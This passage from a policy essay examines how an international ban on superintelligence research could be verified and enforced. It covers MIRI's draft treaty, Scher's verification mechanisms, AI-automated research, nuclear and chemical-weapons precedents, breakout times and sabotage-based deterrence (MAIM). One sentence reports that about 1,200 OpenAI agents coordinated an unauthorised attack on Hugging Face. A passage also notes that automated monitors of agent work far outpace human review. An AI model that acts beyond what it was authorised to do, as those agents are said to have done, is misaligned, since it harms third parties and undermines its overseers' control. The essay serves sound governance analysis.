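Chips can be switched off only at sites that inspectors know about. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a discussion of his working paper, Cankaya calls undeclared data centres a very important problem but leaves them outside his design because he thinks the solutions are more political than technical. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests three safeguards that need no new technology: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Governments could start using these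 quickly, but how well they worked would depend on how many people knew about a secret site and how loyal those people were.

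## Checking a ban on research

A limit on training lasts only as long as methods improve slowly, so MIRI's draft agreement also restricts research. Each country would want to know whether the others were obeying. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips and megawatts of power, but a few people can discuss a new training method in a room and test it on a single server. Forbidden research can also look much like permitted research. The transformer, for example, would have looked like work on translation, because its inventors tested it mainly on that task.

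Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines how governments could detect banned research. He cites an analysis that found about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had taken fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s can do that much computing in under four days, and Scher calls groups of chips this small "effectively undetectable". MIRI's draft would let anyone keep twice as many chips unmonitored and run experiments ten times as large without permission, so its limits on chips and training would not have prevented the experiments behind the methods that needed so little hardware.

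Larger experiments are easier to detect. Many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, and the benefit of some important methods depends on the size of the training run. A secret group could therefore collect promising ideas unnoticed, but it would need more chips to learn which ones worked at the frontier.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher's workshop paper uses MIRI's draft as its framework and doesn't specify exactly which research governments would forbid. He assumes that governments don't trust one another. When he discusses checks on chip use, he also assumes that inspectors have already found the vast majority of AI chips.

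Scher considers three kinds of violator. A state might run a secret project with excellent security. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek would have the skills to break the rules but would generally obey the law. Academics and others with few resources might continue out of conviction, though they would probably make slow progress unless they found a different approach to AI. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut the total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. He calls this estimate speculative, and it depends on how credible enforcement is.

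He groups 28 mechanisms by what they target.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence agencies, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, monitoring software on work devices, review of papers before publication |
| Declared chips | 5 | Inspection of training runs for new methods, automated checks on what people ask models to do |
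| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Security for weights and methods, limits on models that can do AI research |

Five of the 28, including public warnings from leaders and training courses for researchers, are not verification in the usual sense.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to work best against covert projects. For declared organisations he prefers automated checks, in which an AI system would read a company's code and report only suspected violations, so that inspectors would not see the company's trade secrets. The inspectors would still need to know that the system had read all the code and that nobody had tricked it. He also thinks inspecting training on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods would be especially valuable, because a covert group might want to use those chips once it had something worth scaling up.

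These rankings come from an informal weighing of benefits and drawbacks, and Scher does not estimate how often any mechanism would catch a violator. MIRI's earlier *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, since people could use them to test ideas and to run AI systems that generate new ones.

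### A suspected laboratory

Suppose a state laboratory employs 200 people to develop AI for weather forecasting, which the draft permits. A rival government suspects that 20 of them are really working on a way to train large models across many small sites, which the draft forbids.

Staffing records might provide the first clue. Under the draft, inspectors could track where former frontier researchers work, and they might notice that several language model specialists had moved to the weather laboratory. That would prove little, because a ban would leave thousands of such people looking for jobs, and governments would want them to take harmless ones. In 1994 several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to pay former Soviet weapons scientists for peaceful research, and Scher and colleagues suggest similar incentives for AI researchers.

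American and Chinese inspectors could then interview the staff. Twenty people would have to describe forecasting work they had not done, and an inspector who knew the subject might catch inconsistencies. But the draft lets an official from the researcher's own country oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, and that oversight could also stop a frightened researcher from telling the truth. MIRI's earlier study recommends neutral locations and guarantees of safety. Scher's list also includes lie detectors. Scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening, so a failed test could justify further investigation but not an accusation.

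A whistleblower could reveal much more, including the team's method and where it kept its results. If each person independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting the project in a year, a team of 20 has a 33 per cent chance of exposure each year, and a team of 200 has a 98 per cent chance. A government could lower these chances by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely. Other countries could raise the chances by offering money and asylum, including asylum for relatives whom the government might otherwise punish. Scher models the payments on an American programme for reporting financial crimes, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

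Inspectors would also see the code and data for any run above 10²² FLOP that the laboratory declared. They might find the forbidden method there, but a careful team would never use it in a declared run. For most methods, having to avoid declared runs would still be a useful restriction, since the team could not use the method on the largest clusters. It would matter less here, because the purpose of this method is to train models outside monitored facilities.

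If the clues suggested that banned research was taking place, inspectors would want to search the building. Research is difficult to do without notes, code and records of experiments, so a surprise search could show whether the suspicion was correct. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve the search. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site, which the host may not refuse, but no country has ever used this right.

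### How many people can do the work

Checking people individually is feasible only if few people are relevant to frontier AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Hardware companies employ around a million people, and the number with at least basic technical knowledge of AI may be in the tens of millions. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many people are relevant to frontier development.

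Regular interviews would be practical for a group of 30,000 people. An interviewer who saw two people every working day could see about 450 a year, so fewer than 70 interviewers could see them all once a year. If Scher's guess about deterrence is right, the remaining illegal research would equal the work of between 300 and 3,000 of those 30,000 people.

However, these figures mostly cover the people who do the work now, not everyone who could do it. Eight people wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, and an official drawing up a list in 2016 could easily have left some of them off. New graduates would join the pool each year, though a ban on teaching forbidden methods should gradually make the necessary skills rarer. The estimate is therefore most useful against a project that continues today's methods with today's experts, and offers little protection against an unknown group with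 a new approach.

### When AI does the research

The count also assumes that people do most of the research, which became less certain in 2026. Anthropic says that by November its Claude models were writing more than 90 per cent of the code it added to its software. It also says that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, with only high-level human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that for every human workday, its researchers used 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) in mid-August and 5.7 by November.

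*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects most of these figures and notes that companies publish them voluntarily, sporadically and according to their own measures. Agent workdays measure effort, so an agent that fails at the same task all day adds as much to the total as one that succeeds. METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, assessed Anthropic in October. According to the paper, METR found that internal AI systems were probably helping the company improve its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

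People still choose what to investigate, and there is evidence that AI cannot yet do this well. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test in which agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, partly because they kept pursuing ideas that had already failed. The test covered only two papers, and newer models may do better.

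Even agents that only do the engineering would make a secret project harder to detect. If they let the team of 20 at the weather laboratory shrink to five, the chance that someone reports the project in a given year would fall from 33 to about 10 per cent. There would also be fewer people to interview and fewer suspicious job changes.

Agents that could do everything would create a much bigger problem. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if AI reached expert level and cost about as much to run as it does today. If inspectors found 99.9 per cent of the chips in China, they would miss 4,600. Assuming, for illustration, one AI researcher per H100-equivalent, those chips could do the work of about 4,600 researchers,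 nearly as many as the leading companies' technical staff. Some of the chips would have to run experiments instead, and Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on how much a shortage of computing power would slow such research.

Scher accepts that once AI can do the research by itself, a violator needs only computing power. He therefore proposes to stop developers from building such models, for example by limiting code to 5 per cent of a new model's training data and setting a maximum score on tests of AI research. But nobody can yet determine the upper limit of what a model can do, and these rules would not affect models that already exist. Monitored chips could be restricted to running models from an approved list. Developers could also train their models to refuse to help break the treaty, but anyone with the weights could undo that training.

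Scher notes that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But people would struggle to review the amount of material involved. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of its agents' work each week, and that staff read about 50 of them. International inspectors would also have to leave nearly all the reading to AI and persuade rival governments to trust it.

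### What earlier restrictions could verify

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, is the most discouraging precedent. It bans the development of biological weapons but permits peaceful research that uses many of the same organisms and equipment, and it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write it, then broke it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments suspected otherwise but could not prove it. The outside world learned the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

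This history supports Scher's choice of whistleblowers as the best source, but it also shows how long a country may have to wait for one. Suppose 1,000 people in the Soviet programme understood that they were breaking the treaty. Pasechnik's report came after 14 years, which makes one report per 14,000 person-years. At that rate, a team of 20 would stay secret for 700 years on average. The rate would probably be higher today, since few Soviet scientists could travel or speak freely to foreigners and nobody had promised them a reward. But the governments most able to hide a forbidden project are also likely to make it hardest to leave.

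In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they understood the dangers. Researchers generally complied, and in February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety guidelines. The guidelines still ruled out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms. Nobody verified compliance, beyond what scientists knew of one another's work.

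Asilomar supports Scher and colleagues' claim that researchers may accept limits when they share a fear. But the pause lasted only seven months and was meant to let the work continue safely. MIRI wants a halt that could last decades and would end many careers. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was building up Biopreparat to use the same techniques for weapons.

The American rule that nuclear weapons information is "born secret" has lasted longest, but it applies within one country and includes no way to verify compliance. The government usually learns of a violation only when someone publishes or is about to. In the *Progressive* case, a judge stopped the magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government gave up after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call this the only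 case to test the rule directly against the constitutional right to free speech. They add that the government rarely prosecutes people for leaking such secrets, because a trial could reveal more of them. The rule's history suggests that a state can keep most of its own citizens from revealing secrets, but it gives no reason to believe that a rival state has stopped its research.

### Free speech, universities and surveillance

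A US law that classified AI research would probably lead to a prior restraint, an order that forbids someone to publish. US courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. To justify one on national security grounds, the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. Mark and Scher think that AI research would usually count as protected speech, especially at universities, and that training algorithms probably would too, because people write them for other people to read. They expect weights to receive less protection. The government might therefore find it easier to stop a company from releasing a huge model than to stop a student from publishing a method that makes such models cheaper to train.

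Mark and Scher, one of whom wrote the verification study, recommend that any such law explain why a court should allow the restraint. They wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. Chan and colleagues recount that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated an unauthorised attack on the company Hugging Face. Judges may now take the danger more seriously, but a break-in at one company is far from irreparable damage to the nation. The government would also have to connect the danger to a particular paper. The *Progressive* article described a weapon that existed, whereas most papers on training would describe a small step towards something that nobody has built.

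A licensing system for releasing models would have a better chance in court. Mark and Scher say it would need clear criteria, quick decisions and judicial review, and the government would have to justify each refusal.

The draft would restrict what people at universities may study and teach, as well as what they may publish. Scher's list includes registering research plans in advance and submitting results for review before publication. He notes that American researchers already need approval for clinical trials and other studies of human subjects, and he expects automated review of AI research to be much faster. But those approvals protect the people in an experiment. A reviewer of AI research would reject an experiment that is harmless in itself because of what others might do with the result, which the reviewer might have to guess.

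Scher and colleagues reply that they expect the rules to have little effect outside AI, but concede that the rules may have to be fairly broad within it.

Surveillance is a more serious objection because it would affect people who have done nothing wrong. Governments would keep lists of researchers, follow their careers and perhaps install monitoring software on their work computers. Automated checks on AI use would scan the requests of everyone whose model runs on a monitored chip. Scher himself warns that some of these mechanisms could help governments repress political opponents or suppress legitimate research, though he thinks whistleblower programmes carry little of this risk.

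Proponents of the ban answer that AI companies already scan requests for dangerous uses, that automated systems could pass on only suspected violations, and that several countries could jointly oversee the system. Their main reply is that superintelligence would be worse for freedom. If someone built it and could control it, Scher and colleagues write, one to ten people might hold power over it. This reply is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but people who doubt that it is coming would be accepting a definite loss of privacy to avoid a danger they consider unlikely. The safeguards would also depend on the governments that held the lists, including some that already imprison their critics.

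### Open-source development without publication

A ban on publishing better training methods would end much of open-source AI development as it now works. Programmers in many countries improve shared training software in public, often through small changes that anyone can inspect. Officials would have to decide whether a change that made training 5 per cent faster was forbidden before anyone posted it. Scher says the practice of working in public code repositories would have to change in high-risk areas.

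The ban could also cover the software that runs finished models, because Scher and colleagues want to restrict methods that make a model more capable while it runs. The ban on training across many small sites would particularly hurt developers who have few chips and hope to pool them. People could still download Kimi K3, adapt it within the limits and publish tools for particular tasks, but laboratories such as DeepSeek could no longer release technical reports about new methods. Even Z.ai's one-sentence explanation of how it had improved GLM-5.3 might count as sharing forbidden research.

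Publication is the easiest part of a research ban to check, since anyone can see what is published. Stopping it would also slow covert projects, which would have to make for themselves the discoveries they can now read about. But it would remove one way of detecting those projects. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. If publication were banned everywhere, a similar silence would no longer be evidence of a secret project.

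## Who would run a ban and enforce it

Inspectors can report an undeclared data centre or a suspicious laboratory, but someone else has to decide whether it breaks the agreement and what to do about it. A supranational authority's rulings bind even states that disagree with them, while an intergovernmental body's rulings bind only states that consent. The UN Security Council combines the two, since it can order sanctions that all UN members must apply, but any of its five permanent members can veto the order.

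MIRI's draft agreement would put an Executive Council in charge. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. A technical body would work under the Council, and either member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the technical body's Director-General could change a training limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

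Washington and Beijing would therefore keep almost complete control over their own obligations, while other countries would have very little control over theirs. The Council could amend the agreement for everybody. Countries such as France and India could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that it reflects who leads in AI and allows quick decisions. They think the Council may admit other powerful states, but concede that these states will join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests.

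The two Council members would not have to trust the technical body, because each would use its own intelligence agencies to check compliance and the body would have to give both governments everything it learned. This should reassure the two rivals, but a South Korean company that reported a training run would in effect be reporting it to both governments.

The veto is a bigger problem for inspections. A country would have 24 hours to open a suspected site, and could face up to 20 such inspections a year. But the whole Council has to approve each one, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. Routine monitoring of registered sites would continue without a vote, so the veto matters most for unregistered sites.

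### The Baruch Plan

The closest any government has come to proposing supranational control of a technology was in 1946. That January, the UN General Assembly created an atomic energy commission in its first resolution. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led a study to prepare the American position. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer contributed many of the study's main ideas.

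The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published in March 1946, rejected a treaty that relied on inspection alone. If countries kept their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to work out what the owners intended, since the same plant could supply a power station or a bomb program. The report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the mines and do all the dangerous work itself. Any country that ran its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research with radioactive materials.

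The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, its rivals would have plants on theirs, and the seizure would warn them in time to respond. The report set out no punishments.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the plan's proposed authority and added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Acheson thought this unwise, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules. Under Baruch's proposal, the United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones only after the controls were working.

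Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In 1947 the Soviet Union accepted international inspection of declared plants, but it never accepted international ownership.

Each side proposed an order of steps that put the risk on the other. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreigners and give up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The UN commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The approval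 achieved nothing, because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which vetoed it in the Security Council in June 1948.

A better negotiator than Baruch might also have failed, because neither government was acting as if it expected an agreement. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific a few weeks after Baruch's speech.

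An AI agreement would start from a less one-sided position than the nuclear talks did in 1946, since both the United States and China already have advanced models and could stop their large training runs on the same day. But MIRI's draft relies on an arrangement that Acheson and Lilienthal rejected, in which inspectors watch dangerous equipment that states and companies continue to own. An AI equivalent of the international authority they proposed would own the world's large data centres and rent them out. That would make violations easier to recognise, but governments would have to hand over equipment that their banks, hospitals and armies use every day, whereas in 1946 hardly anyone outside the weapons programmes depended on enriched uranium.

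### The existing inspectorates

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is much weaker than the body Baruch proposed. It owns no mines or enrichment plants. It checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian material to make them. Scher and colleagues report that it uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals for this work. Its board of 35 countries can find by majority vote that a state has broken its obligations, and can refer the case to the Security Council.

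The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which began work in 1997, can inspect a site at short notice if a member demands it, but no member has yet demanded such an inspection. Only a three-quarters majority of its council can block one, so its right to inspect is broader than the IAEA's. However, nobody knows whether a powerful state would let inspectors into a secret site.

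| Body | Who owns the dangerous equipment | Who can block the inspection of a suspected site | Who can punish a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority (proposed) | The authority | Nobody | The Security Council, without a veto |
| IAEA | States and companies | The host, at the risk of referral | The Security Council, with a veto |
| OPCW | States and companies | Three quarters of its council | The Security Council, with a veto |
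| MIRI's draft | States and companies | The United States or China | The Executive Council if both members agree, or any party by itself |

Both inspectorates have done well with governments that cooperate. By July 2023 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of every chemical weapon its members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The inspectorates have also caught some governments that did not cooperate, but had no power to make them stop. In 1993 the IAEA, acting partly on American satellite images, demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea where it rightly suspected undeclared plutonium work. North Korea refused and said it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It suspended its withdrawal, but left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

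Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile. International investigators later concluded that its government had kept using chemical weapons. Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions in 2017, and the OPCW's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. Syria was a small country but had a powerful ally, and under MIRI's draft, any country that either Council member wanted to protect would be in a similar position.

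### Who has to join

A ban has to cover every country that could otherwise build the AI it forbids. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They base these figures on Artificial Analysis data from October 2025.

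MIRI's six-month estimate is still consistent with most estimates of the Chinese lag in 2026, which fall between four and eight months. If tighter chip controls increase the lag to nine months, the pause would provide a little more time than MIRI expected.

These figures measure how long Chinese companies take to reach the present American level. These companies could do that during an American pause by distilling models already on sale. After catching up, they would have no stronger model to copy, so they would probably slow down. The Institute for Progress thinks distillation roughly halves the Chinese lag. If so, a pause would delay the next advance by more than six months, but China would still take the lead.

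The estimate of a couple of years is harder to check, because recent measurements compare open models with closed ones and provide little information about developers outside the United States and China. It could easily be too long. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a third country would start with a model only months behind the frontier. It could also hire researchers whom the ban had put out of work. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months. The chips would cost a little over $600 million at 2025 prices, which many governments and some individuals could afford.

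The draft would bar countries outside the agreement from owning large groups of AI chips or the machines that make them. Members could keep using theirs under supervision, which gives other countries a reason to join. The NPT offers a similar bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons get access to civilian nuclear technology in return for accepting inspections.

A ban could work without most countries signing it, but it would need the cooperation of a few fairly small ones. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, South Korea makes much of the memory, and Taiwan's chip factories matter most of all. China would not accept Taiwan as a party to the ban, but Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already allows nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, without belonging to the NPT. They suggest a similar arrangement for its chip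 factories.

The NPT has survived although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. MIRI thinks a superintelligence ban would fail with even one such exception, because a single uncontrolled system would endanger everyone. People who worry more about misuse or an arms race can accept a less complete ban, since a late and poorly equipped violator might do only limited damage.

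### From questions to air strikes

A country that suspected another of breaking the agreement could first demand an explanation, which the other would have to provide within five days. The Executive Council could then order an inspection, more monitoring or the surrender of chips. It could also call for sanctions, and individual members could freeze assets or refuse visas. Export controls would apply to countries outside the agreement from the start.

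The draft lets any member take "Protective Actions" as a last resort if credible evidence shows that a project is forbidden. These include hacking a training run, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and could not use the attack to annex territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

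The milder measures are slow. Years of sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Sanctions on Iran helped produce the 2015 agreement that limited its nuclear programme, but this came nine years after the Security Council first demanded that it stop enriching uranium. A training run is much faster. In the five days that a suspected country would have to explain itself, a site with 100,000 H100s could perform 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly as much as the largest Chinese training runs to date.

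Export controls work before a violation and don't depend on anyone responding to one, so they are the most useful step against countries that don't yet have many chips. But many chips could still be smuggled. If smugglers have taken even 100,000 H100s into China, another country could probably obtain 20,000. Smuggling would be harder once inspectors counted chips at the factories, but that would require the countries where the chips are made to join the ban.

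The draft bases Protective Actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments argue that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but most international lawyers would find it hard to extend this argument to a data centre that might produce a dangerous system months later. A treaty could make its members consent in advance to such strikes on themselves, but it could not give consent for countries that refused to sign.

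A state could also act on bad evidence or in bad faith. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed. Under the draft, the Executive Council would review every Protective Action, but a Council member that had attacked someone on false grounds could veto the review's finding.

### Breakout time

How fast enforcement has to work depends on the breakout time, the time a state would need to build what the agreement forbids after abandoning it. MIRI's draft leaves data centres in place so people can keep using existing models, but a state that expelled the inspectors could use the same chips for training.

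| Size of the training run | With 100,000 H100s | With 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 8 years | 9.5 months |

These times assume that the state can link all the chips at full speed. If inspectors had slowed the connections, the state would first have to replace cables and switches, which could take weeks or longer at a large site. It would also need staff who still remembered how to run frontier training. Nobody knows which row of the table, if any, would be enough for superintelligence. By comparison, American officials said the 2015 nuclear agreement would keep Iran about a year away from having enough uranium for one bomb.

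Scher and colleagues think a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild the chips and the factories if governments destroyed them. They still prefer to keep the chips because they believe monitoring can work, and because destroying the chips would take away the AI that people already use. If they are wrong about monitoring, their agreement could leave other countries only weeks to respond to a violation.

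A member could leave lawfully by giving 12 months' notice, but would have to surrender or disable its large groups of chips before it left. These terms are much stricter than the NPT's, which let a country leave after three months and keep the technology it acquired as a member. A government that wanted to build superintelligence would have no reason to follow these rules. The United States and China could therefore install switches that let each shut down the other's data centres, or chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. They could also place important data centres in third countries that could confiscate them, as Acheson and Lilienthal wanted to spread nuclear plants around the world.

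Scher and colleagues think such mechanisms would need only a little technological investment. That looks optimistic for locks inside chips, because no tamper-resistant prototype works yet. Governments would also be tempted to use a switch that could turn off a rival's data centres as a weapon in an unrelated crisis, and the switch would be an obvious target for hackers.

### When the violator is a great power

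A strike on an AI project in a small country would resemble attacks that have already happened. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles in return, but it had no nuclear weapons. An American strike on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese strike on an American one, could lead to nuclear war. A treaty clause calling such a strike unprovocative would do little to placate the country whose people had been killed.

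A great power could also use its vetoes in the Executive Council and the Security Council to block any formal punishment. Its rival could then only impose its own sanctions, covertly sabotage the project or threaten to resume training itself. That threat might work well if both governments cared mainly about keeping level with each other, because the violator would expect to lose its advantage quickly. It would be a poor remedy for anyone who fears superintelligence itself, because carrying it out would create a second forbidden project.

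Fear of superintelligence may be the best protection against a great power breaking the agreement, because a government that believed superintelligence would kill its citizens would have little reason to cheat. Scher and colleagues include the threat of force largely for leaders who do not believe this and see superintelligence as a prize.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed in 2025 to rely on that threat even without a treaty. They expect that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw that the project was about to give the rival overwhelming power. If every state knows this, all should be deterred from seeking such power. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers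 refrain from attacking each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker.

The sabotage could begin with espionage and small disruptions, such as corrupting a training run, and escalate to cyberattacks on power supplies or to missile strikes on data centres. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states can already do this, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground and most laboratories have poor security. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors with no human involvement. States would discuss these triggers beforehand and signal how they would escalate.

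The analogy with nuclear deterrence is loose. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival has finished. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why retaliation would come too late. It assumes that the first state to control AGI would dominate the other completely, leaving nobody able to strike back. Its model of a nuclear first strike says that an attacker should go ahead only if the prize is worth more than

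V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the probability of success, D is the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails and I is the cost of trying. Suppose that trying costs 1, failure costs 1,000 and the chance of success is 10 per cent. The prize then has to be worth more than 9,010.

The same formula applies to a bid for superintelligence that rivals try to sabotage. With the same 10 per cent chance of success, but only a data centre worth 1 to lose, the prize has to be worth more than 19. A leader who expected lasting dominance might well value it that highly. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make a similar objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, they argue that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason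 to stop. States could increase the losses from failure by threatening wider attacks, but this would also make war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat helps even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money and time protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also doubt that a state would continue whatever the consequences if it expected others to keep escalating. Their doubt is plausible for a cautious government, but less so for one that thinks it is a few weeks from winning.

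Critics of using the threat of sabotage to deter AI projects disagree most with its supporters about when a state should act. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI advances in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. For example, the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "led" had reached 26 per cent by August 2026. A government that waited for 100 per cent might act too late, but one that acted at 50 per cent would be attacking a company for using its own product. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise limit. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would lead to nuclear retaliation, and nobody has tested the limit.

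A state that attacks a power grid knows it has done so, but a laboratory could move towards automated research without its government deciding anything. Foreign governments could not tell from satellite images how much of the work people still did. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* focuses on this problem. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could cause conflict, but say the same is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. They want states to reduce the danger by letting one another verify what their data centres are doing.

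How much time states would have to respond is also disputed. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, which would leave time for sabotage. If Abecassis is right, states would need to act earlier, when the evidence of danger was weaker. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the current proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated limit and a credible threat.

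A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out could bring nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to that of nuclear war. They also worry that advanced AI would make it hard to identify an attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the fear of sabotage can deter a project no matter who the saboteur might be. But this leaves the risk that a government would blame the wrong country for an attack and retaliate against it.

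MAIM also depends on AI projects staying easy to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against protecting them so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. This advice conflicts with the security that a national project would need to keep its weights from China. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. It also expects deterrence to slow AI for a while but not stop it permanently.

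Some researchers at RAND instead want to make AI projects more resilient to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that if American AI were more resilient, an attack would achieve less and rivals would have less reason to attempt one. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Both proposals would probably make a crisis less dangerous, but well-protected data centres would also make it harder to enforce a ban by force.

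People who want nobody to build superintelligence could not rely on MAIM in place of a treaty. It deters bids for dominance but lets every state keep improving its AI, and it has no equivalent of the draft treaty's limits on small training runs. It also could do nothing about the open-weight models that criminals already have.

MAIM could support a treaty, and MIRI's draft already includes much of it as Protective Actions. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would give states the clear trigger that MAIM lacks, and they would learn more from inspections than they can from satellites. The threat of sabotage would in turn help enforce an agreement whose two strongest members can veto any formal punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as a route to enforceable agreements, and states could begin it before anyone signs a treaty.

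Sabotage and inspection can also interfere with each other. An inspector who learns how a data centre works also learns how to disable it. In the 1990s American intelligence used the UN's inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, which gave Iraq an argument for keeping the inspectors out. Chinese and American officials would likewise suspect each other's inspectors of spying, with good reason if both countries had a policy of sabotage.

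## Why the United States and China have not agreed to a ban

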